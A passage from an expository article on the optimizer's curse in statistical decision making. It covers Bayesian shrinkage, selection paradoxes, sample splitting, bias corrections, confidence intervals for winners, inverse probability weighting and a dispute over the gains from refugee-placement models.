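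Staying close to the data would avoid many of these errors, but Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) warn in *Is novelty predictable?* that a designer who never goes beyond the data cannot find anything new. They also warn that a designer who trusts a model too far beyond its data is likely to "design rubbish".

### What would protect the decision maker

Sample splitting works if the second model's predictions are unbiased for every action the policy might choose. The first model's overestimates then don't affect the evaluation, and the second model's errors average to zero.

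Unbiased estimates are easy to get when there are only a few actions and the same one will be chosen for everyone. A company testing three versions of a web page can show each version to a random group of visitors, and each group's average is an unbiased estimate for that version. This is much harder when the action depends on personal characteristics, because most combinations of characteristics and action have too few cases for a reliable average. The analyst then needs a model to estimate outcomes for those combinations, and usually cannot confirm that the model is unbiased where data are scarce.

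The alternative is to get data on the chosen action. In the first example, a single trial at t = 1 would return 0 instead of 99.5. In the second, the agency could look only at people who went to A. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a hundred of them would be enough to estimate the effect of the score at A with a standard error of about 0.1. When b is 1, that error is small enough to easily distinguish the true effect of 1 from the model's 0.5.

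Fannjiang and colleagues offer a partial safeguard when new trials are expensive. Their method puts a range around the prediction for a new design, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the designs the search would produce. A 90 per cent range contains the true result at least 90 per cent of the time over repeated data sets and designs, even if the model is wrong. This guarantee is an average, so it may not hold for a particular design. It also requires that the past data could have included the kinds of design the search proposes, so the method cannot replace data coverage.

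## Does Bayesian shrinkage remove the curse?

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates before comparing them. The executive starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how likely she thought each possible true value was before the analysts reported, given what she believed about projects of that kind. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate, which gives a *posterior distribution* for each project. She ranks the projects by the averages of these distributions, known as the *posterior means*.

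### A weighted average

Suppose the true values of such projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate v has a normal error with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of a true value μ by the probability density of the estimate v if μ is right:

posterior density ∝ exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(v − μ)²/2σ²)

This is another normal curve in μ, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives (v − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ². Solving for μ,

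posterior mean = w × v + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is close to 1 if the estimate is precise compared with the spread of true values, and close to 0 if it is very noisy. Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and moves noisier ones further.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an everyday example of shrinkage in his post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three reviews averaging 5 stars would score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

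### Two choices that shrinkage changes

In both of the following cases the prior mean is 8 and the prior standard deviation is 2.

| Case | Option | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| One | B | 12 | 4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Two | A | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Two | B | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

In case one, the greedy rule picks B, but B's high estimate is mostly noise, so shrinkage changes the choice to A. In case two, both estimates are below the average for such projects. The greedy rule picks A, but shrinkage changes the choice to B, the less certain option, because A is almost certainly a poor project, while B may well be an ordinary one with an unlucky estimate. Shrinkage therefore differs from an uncertainty penalty, which would count against B in both cases.

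If every estimate has the same standard error and every option has the same prior, w is the same for all of them. A higher estimate then always means a higher posterior mean, so the ranking stays the same. The executive picks the same project as before but budgets for less.

### Why the disappointment averages zero

The proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* works for any prior and any pattern of errors, as long as the decision maker has described both correctly. Take all the repetitions in which the analysts report one particular set of estimates. The decision maker picks the same option in all of them, and its true value averages its posterior mean, because that is what a posterior mean is. So, given the estimates,

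average disappointment = posterior mean(chosen) − posterior mean(chosen) = 0

This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The same reasoning shows that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean is the best available choice. Given the estimates, each option's expected true value is its posterior mean, so no other rule can do better on average. Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address this point.

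The earlier proof that unbiased estimates never lead to negative expected disappointment held the true values fixed and repeated only the study. Here, each repetition also draws new true values from the prior. An executive who happens to face an unusually bad set of projects should still expect some disappointment, but this is offset by the results from better-than-usual sets.

The post also raises a puzzle. With a very wide prior, w is nearly 1 and the posterior means are nearly the same as the raw estimates. How can one set of numbers be free of the curse when the other isn't? The answer is that the proof requires the true values to be as spread out as the prior. For ten options with equally noisy estimates, the winning estimate averages 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean, and a share 1 − w of that excess is error. The expected disappointment under the greedy rule is therefore

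1.54 × σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

This is 1.09 if σ and τ are both 1, and it approaches zero as τ grows, because errors seldom affect which option is chosen when the options' true values differ greatly.

### Learning the prior from the options

The decision maker may not know the prior, but the estimates contain information about it. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates across options is roughly τ² + σ². In an approach called *empirical Bayes*, a decision maker who knows σ subtracts σ² from this variance to estimate τ², and uses the average estimate as the prior mean.

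Bayesian shrinkage works on the ten boxes of coins from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The noise on each of the nine unreliable labels was the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5. The nine labels average 48.6 coins and have a variance of 71.5, leaving about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Each label therefore gets a weight of only 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. That is less than the 50 coins in the reliable box, so the analyst now correctly chooses the reliable box.

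The margin was small, though, and nine labels are too few to estimate a variance well. If the estimate of the leftover variance had been 10 instead of 5, the box marked 60 would still have ranked first.

A *hierarchical model* allows for this by giving the prior's mean and spread a distribution, then averaging over the plausible values. In Smith and Winkler's version, the estimates shrink towards a point between the decision maker's initial prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that his 2007 article with Rogard and Lu also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

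Learning a common prior assumes that the options are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the estimates, the analyst has no reason to expect any option to be better than another.

### Dawid's selection paradox

Non-Bayesian statisticians usually correct an estimate if they chose it for being the highest. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian makes no such correction. The posterior is already conditioned on all the data, so learning that an option had the highest estimate does not change it.

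Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run had ten drugs with true effects drawn from a standard normal distribution and measurement errors with a variance of 4, so w was 0.2. In 500 runs he picked a drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measured effect. When he regressed true effects on measured effects, the slope was 0.19 for the randomly picked drugs and 0.20 for the highest-scoring ones. A drug with a given measured effect was just as good on average whether it had been picked at random or for having the highest measured effect.

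An analyst who specifies a normal prior with a known mean and variance is claiming to know the whole population of drugs, as if she had already seen thousands of true effects, so nine more noisy measurements can't add to that knowledge. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves", even when they say little about any single drug.

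Selection does matter if the competing estimates are all of the same thing. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) describes someone who tests one drug 200 times, splits the results at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. A Bayesian must allow for this selection, because the nine unreported averages are also evidence about the drug. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for companies that test product changes. The posteriors need no further correction if a company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, but they do if it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

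The other drugs also matter once the analyst allows for uncertainty about the population. Senn supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical family whose average effect is unknown. The variance of a single drug's effect is still 1, but part of it now comes from differences between families and the rest from differences within them. In his example, the drug with the highest measured effect scores 3, the 99 others average 1, and the error variance is 0.5. Without families, the top drug's posterior mean is 2. If all the variance is between families, it falls to about 1.0, because drugs in the same family are then equally good. If a quarter of the variance is between families, it rises to about 2.2, because an average of 1 suggests a better family than usual.

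These priors give the same answer for a drug tested alone but very different answers for the best of a hundred. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, Dawid said that when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose again that there are ten options, with a true spread and a standard error both equal to 1, so the correct w is 0.5. If the decision maker's prior mean is too high by 1, all her posterior means are too high by 0.5, and she can expect to be disappointed by that amount however many options she compares. If her prior mean is too low by 1, she can expect a pleasant surprise of the same size.

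Errors in the prior's spread matter more when there are many options. The winning estimate averages 2.18 above the mean. Someone who believes τ is 2 uses a weight of 0.8 and expects 80 per cent of that excess to be real, when only half is. Her expected disappointment is 0.3 × 2.18, or 0.65, compared with 1.09 for someone who makes no adjustment. A prior twice as wide as it should be removes only about 40 per cent of the curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests people usually err in this direction, because those who know little tend to choose wide priors.

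These mistakes can affect the choice only when the standard errors are unequal. In case one above, with a prior standard deviation of 2, A remains the better choice for any prior mean below 9.3. With a prior mean of 8, A remains better for any prior standard deviation below 3.7. Beyond those limits, B is better. In case two, B remains the better choice as long as the prior mean is above 6.3 or, with a prior mean of 8, the standard deviation is below 5.4. The decision maker can often make such a choice with only a rough idea of the prior.

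The loss can be bigger when the options aren't exchangeable. Suppose half of the executive's projects are at home, with true values averaging 10, and half are abroad, with true values averaging 6. The standard deviation within each group is 1, and every estimate has a standard error of 2. An analyst who ignores the difference between the groups uses one prior with a mean of 8 and a variance of 5. A project abroad estimated at 10.5 then gets a posterior mean of 9.4 and a project at home estimated at 10 gets 9.1, so he recommends the project abroad. With a separate prior for each group, the posterior means are 6.9 for the project abroad and 10 for the one at home. By following his recommendation, the executive loses about 3.1 on average compared with choosing the project at home.

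### Shrinking some estimates less than others

Mudd and colleagues work at Meta, where teams run many randomised experiments and launch the changes that seem to work. If most changes do almost nothing but a few have large effects, ordinary shrinkage with a single prior for all experiments reduces the estimates for the rare big successes too much, as if they were mostly luck.

Their hybrid method starts by estimating τ from past experiments, choosing the value that makes the past results most probable. It then gives each new experiment its own prior variance, which increases with the size of the estimated effect. With a prior mean of 0, as they use in practice,

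prior variance for this experiment = (v² + τ²)/4

The rest of the calculation is the usual weighted average. The next table compares the two methods when σ and τ are both 1.

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

The hybrid method shrinks small estimates more and barely changes very large ones. This is risky because the largest estimates are most exposed to the curse. If true effects follow the normal prior, an estimate of 5 should shrink to 2.5, but the hybrid figure is 1.8 higher than that. The proof of zero disappointment doesn't cover the hybrid method, because the method uses each estimate to set its own prior.

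Mudd and colleagues compared both methods with the raw estimates in simulations where a change had to pass a significance test to be selected. With a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias among the selected changes, and no other method did better. Ordinary shrinkage did worse as the average true effect moved away from the assumed 0, and it was less accurate than the raw estimates when the true effects had very heavy tails. The hybrid method did better than the raw estimates in all these conditions.

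They also simulated cases where launches depended on two results, such as clicks and revenue, but the analyst looked only at revenue. The hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage if the two effects were strongly correlated, but its average squared error was larger.

For a test on real data, they used 167 Meta experiments that teams had later repeated on new samples, and compared each method's estimate from the first experiment with the result of the second. The average absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12 per cent lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21 per cent lower). The improvement relative to the true effects was probably larger, because the repeat experiments also contained noise that no method can predict. The test measured only forecast accuracy, so it does not show whether Meta would have launched better changes.

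### Priors for charities

Meta can learn a prior from its own records. Donors who compare charities usually have no comparable records, and people have long argued about what they should do instead.

Karnofsky's post was aimed at donors who multiply several rough guesses and give to the charity with the highest result. In one of his examples, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but your wild guess is that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Ranking by raw estimates means letting the child drown. He also worries that such donors would give charities no reason to be open about their work, because details might lower a flattering estimate. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that the organisation later found serious faults in a well-known set of figures on how much good different kinds of aid do per dollar.

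He proposes the normal model as a guide and applies it to extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with a standard error that is also X. The posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), or roughly 1/X when X is large. A claim of 100 therefore gives a posterior mean of about 0.01, and a claim of 1,000 gives about 0.001.

That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, of the charity recommender Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should shrink their estimates, but argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such extreme cases. Mudd and colleagues' hybrid formula shrinks the same claim of 100 only to about 20, which is 2,000 times the earlier result. However, they designed the formula for product tests, where nobody makes claims this extreme.

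The width of the prior also matters. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for $100. He assumed that this figure was at the edge of the best 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about $4,500. Barry thought the width of the prior was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

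Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't justify a particular prior. It isn't clear, for example, whether a donor should compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. He preferred to rely on intuition, and thought a formal prior would often leave out too much of what he knew. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, written under the name lukeprog, called the solution "rather straightforward", but one reader replied that it wasn't obvious which prior to use.

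Chris Smith, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, developed this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that Bayesian adjustment may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and accurately measured results. Most donors have neither, and he thinks a prior they make up can be as unreliable as the estimate it is meant to correct. When he tries to guess the chance that someone will develop a computer emulation of a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. He thinks a calculation based on numbers like that only looks rigorous. He also objects to Karnofsky calling his own intuitions a prior, because anyone who had a prior could write it down and do the calculation.

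One reply is that donors can't avoid the problem by leaving out the prior. Ranking charities by their raw estimates gives the same order as using an extremely wide prior, which is a strong and implausible assumption. Karnofsky similarly responds to people who say their prior is too weak to matter by arguing that everyone has seen what some of their own actions achieved, and that this is enough to make an enormous claim doubtful. A donor can also try several reasonable priors and see whether the choice changes, as in the two cases above. This seems right, but it helps less when reasonable priors are as far apart as Barry's.

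Smith wouldn't use raw estimates either, and recommends looking for charities that seem good under several different models. His example is insecticide-treated bed nets, where the evidence includes randomised trials, falling malaria rates in countries that hand out nets, and the known effect of insecticide on mosquitoes. Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions with several unrelated lines of support, which makes sense under the normal model. In case one, B had a single estimate of 12 with a standard error of 4. If four independent studies of that quality averaged 12, the standard error would be 2 and the posterior mean would be 10, enough to rank B above A.

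So the two men disagree more about whether to call the reasoning Bayesian than about which charities to trust. Smith also suggests funding more projects whose results donors can measure soon, to learn how reliable their models are. Those results would gradually give donors the kind of record Meta uses to estimate its prior.

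## How can the gain from a chosen action be estimated honestly?

An executive without a usable prior can still forecast a project's gain realistically if she separates choosing the project from estimating its gain. She can choose with one set of data and estimate the gain with another, or she can use all the data to choose and then work out how much the choosing inflated the winning estimate.

### Splitting the sample

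Sample splitting uses one part of the data, say half, to choose the action and the rest to report its gain. If the estimates are unbiased, the reported gain is too.

The cost is that the analyst has less data for both tasks. Suppose two options differ in true value by 1, and all the data together would give each an independent estimate with a standard error of 1. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the expected regret for two options:

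expected regret = gap × Φ(−gap / standard error of the difference)

Using half the data instead of all of it raises the standard error of the difference from √2 to 2 and the regret from 0.24 to 0.31. It also raises the standard error of the reported value from 1 to 1.41.

In *cross-fitting*, the analyst swaps the roles of the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two estimates. This recovers some precision. But if she then makes her choice using all the data, the average is slightly too low (by 0.07 here), because she would pick the worse option more often with half the data than with all of it.

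The overestimate can be much larger when data are scarce. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives the example of a firm with 100 possible projects, of which 14 are worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1 each. The firm has three measurements of every project, each with an error variance of 2, and adopts every project whose average measurement is positive. On average, it adopts 12.5 good projects and 9.5 bad ones, for a true total of 2.97. The estimates for the adopted projects add up to 18.36, more than the 14 that a firm with perfect knowledge would earn.

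Leave-one-out cross-validation sets aside one measurement at a time, chooses with the other two and evaluates the choice with the one set aside. The estimated gain is −1.86, which suggests the firm would do better to adopt nothing. This is about right for a firm with only two measurements, which would adopt 11.8 good projects and 13.6 bad ones, but wrong for a firm that uses all three.

### Correcting the estimate with a formula

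Gupta and colleagues keep all the data for the choice and subtract an estimate of the overstatement. If every error has standard deviation σ, then

overstatement = σ × (rate at which the average winning total rises with σ)

To see why, we can stretch every error by 1 per cent. The firm had already picked the projects with the highest estimated total, so small changes in its selection hardly affect that total. The total therefore changes by 1 per cent of the summed errors in the chosen estimates, which is 1 per cent of the overstatement. In the example, σ is 0.816 and the rate is 18.8, so the overstatement is their product, 15.4. Subtracting it from the estimated total of 18.36 gives the true total of 2.97.

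The firm sees only one set of estimates, so it has to approximate the rate by changing the amount of noise slightly. A smaller change makes the correction less biased but more variable. In a million simulations, Gupta and colleagues found that the corrected total averaged 2.95. Their method assumes that the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, and that the total is the sum of the chosen items' unknown values. It works best with many decisions, when a change in one data point affects few of them. They also tested it on ambulance dispatch, using records of cardiac arrests in Ontario. As the problem grew while the amount of data stayed fixed, the bias of their estimate shrank towards zero, but the bias of cross-validation did not.

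Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, extend the Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for the fact that a model fits its own data too well. Their correction depends on how much the data move the decision and how much the decision moves the cost. When the decision is a single number that minimises the average cost over n observations, it is approximately

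understated cost = variance of the cost's slope / (n × curvature)

where the slope and curvature are the first and second derivatives of the cost at the best decision. Suppose the decision is a forecast, the cost is its squared error, and there are ten observations with a variance of 1. The slope then has a variance of 4 and the curvature is 2, so the correction is 0.2. The best forecast has an average cost of 0.9 on the data and 1.1 on new cases, which is exactly that difference.

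Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the investor had to decide how cautious to be. The uncorrected figures underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, but the corrected figures were accurate enough to identify the best level of caution. Their method solves the optimisation problem once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation would solve it 100 times. Unlike cross-validation, however, it requires the analyst to know the cost function and the decision rule well enough to calculate how they respond to small changes.

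### Intervals for the winner

A decision maker may also want a range for the gain. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can contain the chosen action's true value much less than 95 per cent of the time, especially when there are many options.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) corrects the interval by conditioning on which option won. Suppose A beats B, and B's estimate is 10. A's estimate must then be above 10, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below 10 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value of A that would put the observed estimate at the median of this truncated distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whichever option wins. The ends of the interval are found the same way, using other quantiles in place of the median. The results below are for independent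 errors with a standard error of 1.

| A's estimate | Usual interval | Corrected estimate | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11.0 to 15.0 | 13.0 | 11.0 to 15.0 |
| 11 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 10.7 | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| 10.2 | 8.2 to 12.2 | 6.9 | −8.3 to 11.7 |

The estimate for a clear winner needs almost no correction, but after a near tie the interval is too wide to be useful, and the average length of these intervals is infinite. This is because an estimate just above the cut-off suggests that the true value is low but gives little information about how low.

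Andrews and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid. It starts with a wide interval that holds for all the options at once and applies the conditional calculation inside it, so the result is never longer than that interval. The guarantee holds on average over the options that might win, but not for each possible winner. Both methods assume normally distributed estimates with known variances and correlations, which is usually reasonable in large samples. In an experiment on matching charitable donations, the corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the usual interval.

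The *zoom correction* of Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, tests every possible set of true values against the data and keeps those that the data do not contradict. It does not condition on which option won. Each test allows large errors for options far below the best one, so nearly all of the 5 per cent error allowance goes to options near the best. The interval for the winner covers its values in all the sets that remain. For the near tie in the table, this interval is 8.0 to 12.4. For the clear winner it is 10.8 to 15.2, which is a little wider than necessary, but it approaches the usual interval as the lead grows. The method requires only a limit on how likely large errors are, and the errors can depend on each other in any way.

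Adding a little randomness to the choice also helps. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods, with choices almost as good as taking the top options.

### When a correction is worth making

Berman and colleagues compared nine of these methods in simulated tests of two options on 20 to 100 people. They measured the gap between the options as d, the difference in true means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

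Choosing the action with the higher average in the full data always gave the lowest regret. Splitting the sample made the choice worse, and corrections applied after the choice could not improve it.

Correction was worthwhile for getting an unbiased forecast of what the chosen option will deliver when the gap d was between 0 and 0.5, and cross-fitting worked best. At a d of 0.8, the uncorrected estimate was best on every measure. Even at moderate gaps, the uncorrected estimate often had a lower average squared error than the corrected ones, because a correction adds noise as well as removing bias. If a company will replace a well-tested web page only when it is confident the new one is better, that noise could leave it too unsure to make a worthwhile change.

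These cut-offs apply only to small tests. A d of 0.8 is four standard errors of the difference with 50 people per option, and a d of 0.16 is also four standard errors with 1,250 per option. The gap measured in standard errors is therefore a better guide than d.

Berman and colleagues also matched a simulation to experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing web pages. The simulation had 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions of a page, and 82 per cent of the versions made no difference. With few versions, cross-fitting had the least bias and Bayesian shrinkage had the lowest squared error. With more versions, the lowest squared error came from the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the data and measures how much the winner is overstated in them.

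### Counting the cases that match the policy

All of these methods start from estimates that are unbiased, or nearly so, for each option, but a fitted model's predictions may not be, as the peak and ridge regression examples showed.

*Inverse probability weighting* avoids the model. It uses only people who happened to receive the action that the policy recommends for them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. For each person, let Y be the outcome under the recommended action and p the probability that they received that action. Let M be 1 if they did receive it and 0 otherwise. The estimated value of the policy is

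plain weighting = average of M × Y/p

*Augmented* weighting starts from the model's prediction m for the recommended action and uses the matching cases to correct it:

augmented weighting = average of [m + M × (Y − m)/p]

Since M has mean p, the first expression has mean Y. The second has mean m + (Y − m), which is also Y however wrong the model is, so a bad model adds noise but not bias.

In the agency's ridge regression example, with b set to 1, someone with a score of −1 would get an outcome of −1 at location A, but the model predicts −0.5. Suppose ten such people each had a 10 per cent chance of going to A, and the new policy would send them all there. Model-based evaluation gives an estimate of −0.5. The estimates from the two weighting methods depend on how many of the ten actually went to A.

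| Number who went to A | Probability | Plain weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −3 | −2 |

Both methods average −1, the correct answer. Their standard deviations are 0.95 and 0.47, so even this poor model halves the noise. A common variant of plain weighting divides by the total weight of the matching cases instead of the number of people. Here it gives exactly −1 whenever anyone went to A.

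Weighting requires the analyst to know the probabilities of the past assignments, or to estimate them from everything that influenced both the assignments and the outcomes. Every recommended action must have had some chance of being assigned, and one person's assignment must not affect another's outcome. The analyst must also choose the policy with separate data, or the optimiser's curse will again inflate the estimate. If the probabilities are wrong, augmented weighting still works in large samples as long as the model is right.

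The main weakness is noise when there are many actions. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over 43 locations, only about 23 would have gone where a new policy would send them. If 34 per cent of them were employed, the standard error of that rate would be about 10 percentage points. A policy that raised employment by 10 points would be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing.

### What published studies do

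Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science*, a leading journal for this kind of research, for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, read those in full and kept 55.

Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

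The survey shows that readers of these papers usually have no independent check on the size of the gain. It covers only one journal and does not show that any particular gain was false.

### The dispute over refugee placement

In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed in *Science* that resettlement agencies use a model to decide where to send refugees. The model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each location, and an algorithm then assigns people to the available places so that predicted employment is as high as possible. Their study and a later one by another team used model-based evaluation to estimate gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

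Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the American data but offered no possible gain. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal part and a location part. Some people were more employable and some places had more jobs, but no one was especially suited to any place. With every location full, moving people around could not change the expected employment rate.

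They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others to 43 locations. With the 2018 study's method, the model-based estimate was a gain of around 60 per cent. Two other types of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones. Retraining on resampled data removed most of the false gain for one type of model in this simulation, but not in other simulations they tried. Plain weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful.

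This result shows that model-based evaluation can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, so such an estimate is weak evidence by itself. Bastani and colleagues say the result does not prove that the real placement policies are ineffective.

They had sent their criticism to the original team, who replied in Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The reply applies weighting to real placements, including the data, predictions and assignments of the 2018 study, where the observed employment rate was 33.7 per cent. For that study, the model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, while augmented weighting gave an estimate of 9.6 and plain weighting 14.2.

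The next table gives the results of all ten versions of the analysis, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals. Some versions merge the smallest locations into one, and some estimate the past assignment probabilities from refugees' characteristics instead of using each location's overall share. The 2016 analyses use newer models and assign refugees either all at once or as they arrive.

| Version | Model | Augmented weighting | Plain weighting |
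|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| 2018 study, merged | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| 2018 study, estimated probabilities | 13.2 | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) |
| 2018 study, merged, estimated probabilities | 12.5 | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) |
| 2016, all at once | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
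| 2016, on arrival | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| 2016, all at once, merged | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| 2016, on arrival, merged | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |
| 2016, all at once, estimated probabilities | 8.4 | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) |
| 2016, on arrival, estimated probabilities | 6.8 | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) |

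All the weighted estimates are positive, and augmented weighting gives a higher figure than the model in seven of the ten versions. Another variant of augmented weighting, which uses the share of refugees recommended for each location who actually went there, gives gains of 8.0 to 14.7 points, with every interval above zero. These results are reasonable evidence that better placement would raise employment. But the ten versions reuse the same refugees and outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be. The evidence also depends on the agency having placed people without regard to their job prospects. Bansak and colleagues believe it did, based on their own checks and conversations with its staff.

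The intervals are too wide to support their further claim that the results show the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 estimates. In the first row, the data are consistent with the model overstating the gain by up to 17.7 points or understating it by up to 10.4.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models' predictions may have been too conservative. Boosted trees and Bayesian models both pull predictions towards the average, so they could identify good matches while understating how good those matches are. This is plausible, but regularisation does not guarantee conservative predictions, since it produced the false gain in the ridge regression example.

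Both teams now agree that weighting is the better test, and the remaining problem is that its estimates are noisy. Halving the width of their intervals would take about four times as many refugees. Merging small locations can also reduce the noise, but makes the policy less precise. Bastani and colleagues have proposed choosing policies partly for their chance of passing a later significance test.

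## How does an uncertainty penalty change the choice?

A decision maker can also allow for uncertainty while she is choosing, instead of correcting the forecast afterwards. An *uncertainty penalty* lowers each prediction in proportion to its uncertainty, and she takes the action with the highest result:

penalised score = prediction − λ × standard deviation of the prediction

The decision maker chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives the greedy rule. If λ is large enough that the true value very probably lies above the score, the score is called a *lower confidence bound*.

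The next table applies the rule to the two cases from the discussion of shrinkage, where the prior mean was 8 and the prior standard deviation was 2.

| Case | Option | Estimate | Standard error | Posterior mean | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 9 | 8 |
| One | B | 12 | 4 | 8.8 | 8 | 4 |
| Two | A | 6 | 1 | 6.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Two | B | 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 1 | −3 |

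In case one, A scores 10 − λ and B scores 12 − 4λ, so the choice switches from B to A once λ exceeds 2/3. Shrinkage also picks A. In case two, A has both the higher estimate and the smaller standard error, so the penalty picks A for every λ, but shrinkage picks B. If the prior is right, A is worse than B by 1.0 on average.

Shrinkage raises B's estimate towards the prior mean. The penalty isn't based on typical values, so it can only lower an uncertain option's score, no matter how low its estimate already is.

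Shrinkage and a penalty disagree less often among high estimates, because both lower these estimates and lower the noisy ones more. In case one, shrinkage lowers B by 3.2 and A by 0.4, while a penalty with λ = 0.8 lowers B by 3.2 and A by 0.8. Like shrinkage with a common prior, a penalty leaves the ranking unchanged if all the standard errors are equal.

A decision maker can also shrink the estimates first and then subtract λ times the posterior standard deviation. In case two, these standard deviations are 0.89 for A and 1.79 for B, so B stays ahead until λ exceeds about 1.12.

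The uncertainty penalty is meant for a decision maker who must choose using existing records. One who can try many actions and learn from each may want to add a multiple of the uncertainty to each action's estimated value instead of subtracting it, because she learns something even from a poor result.

### A penalty for distance from the data

Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, designed a penalty for choices such as drug doses and prices, where the data are records of past decisions. They minimise a cost, so they add the penalty instead of subtracting it:

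penalised cost = predicted cost + λ₁ × standard deviation + λ₂ × average distance

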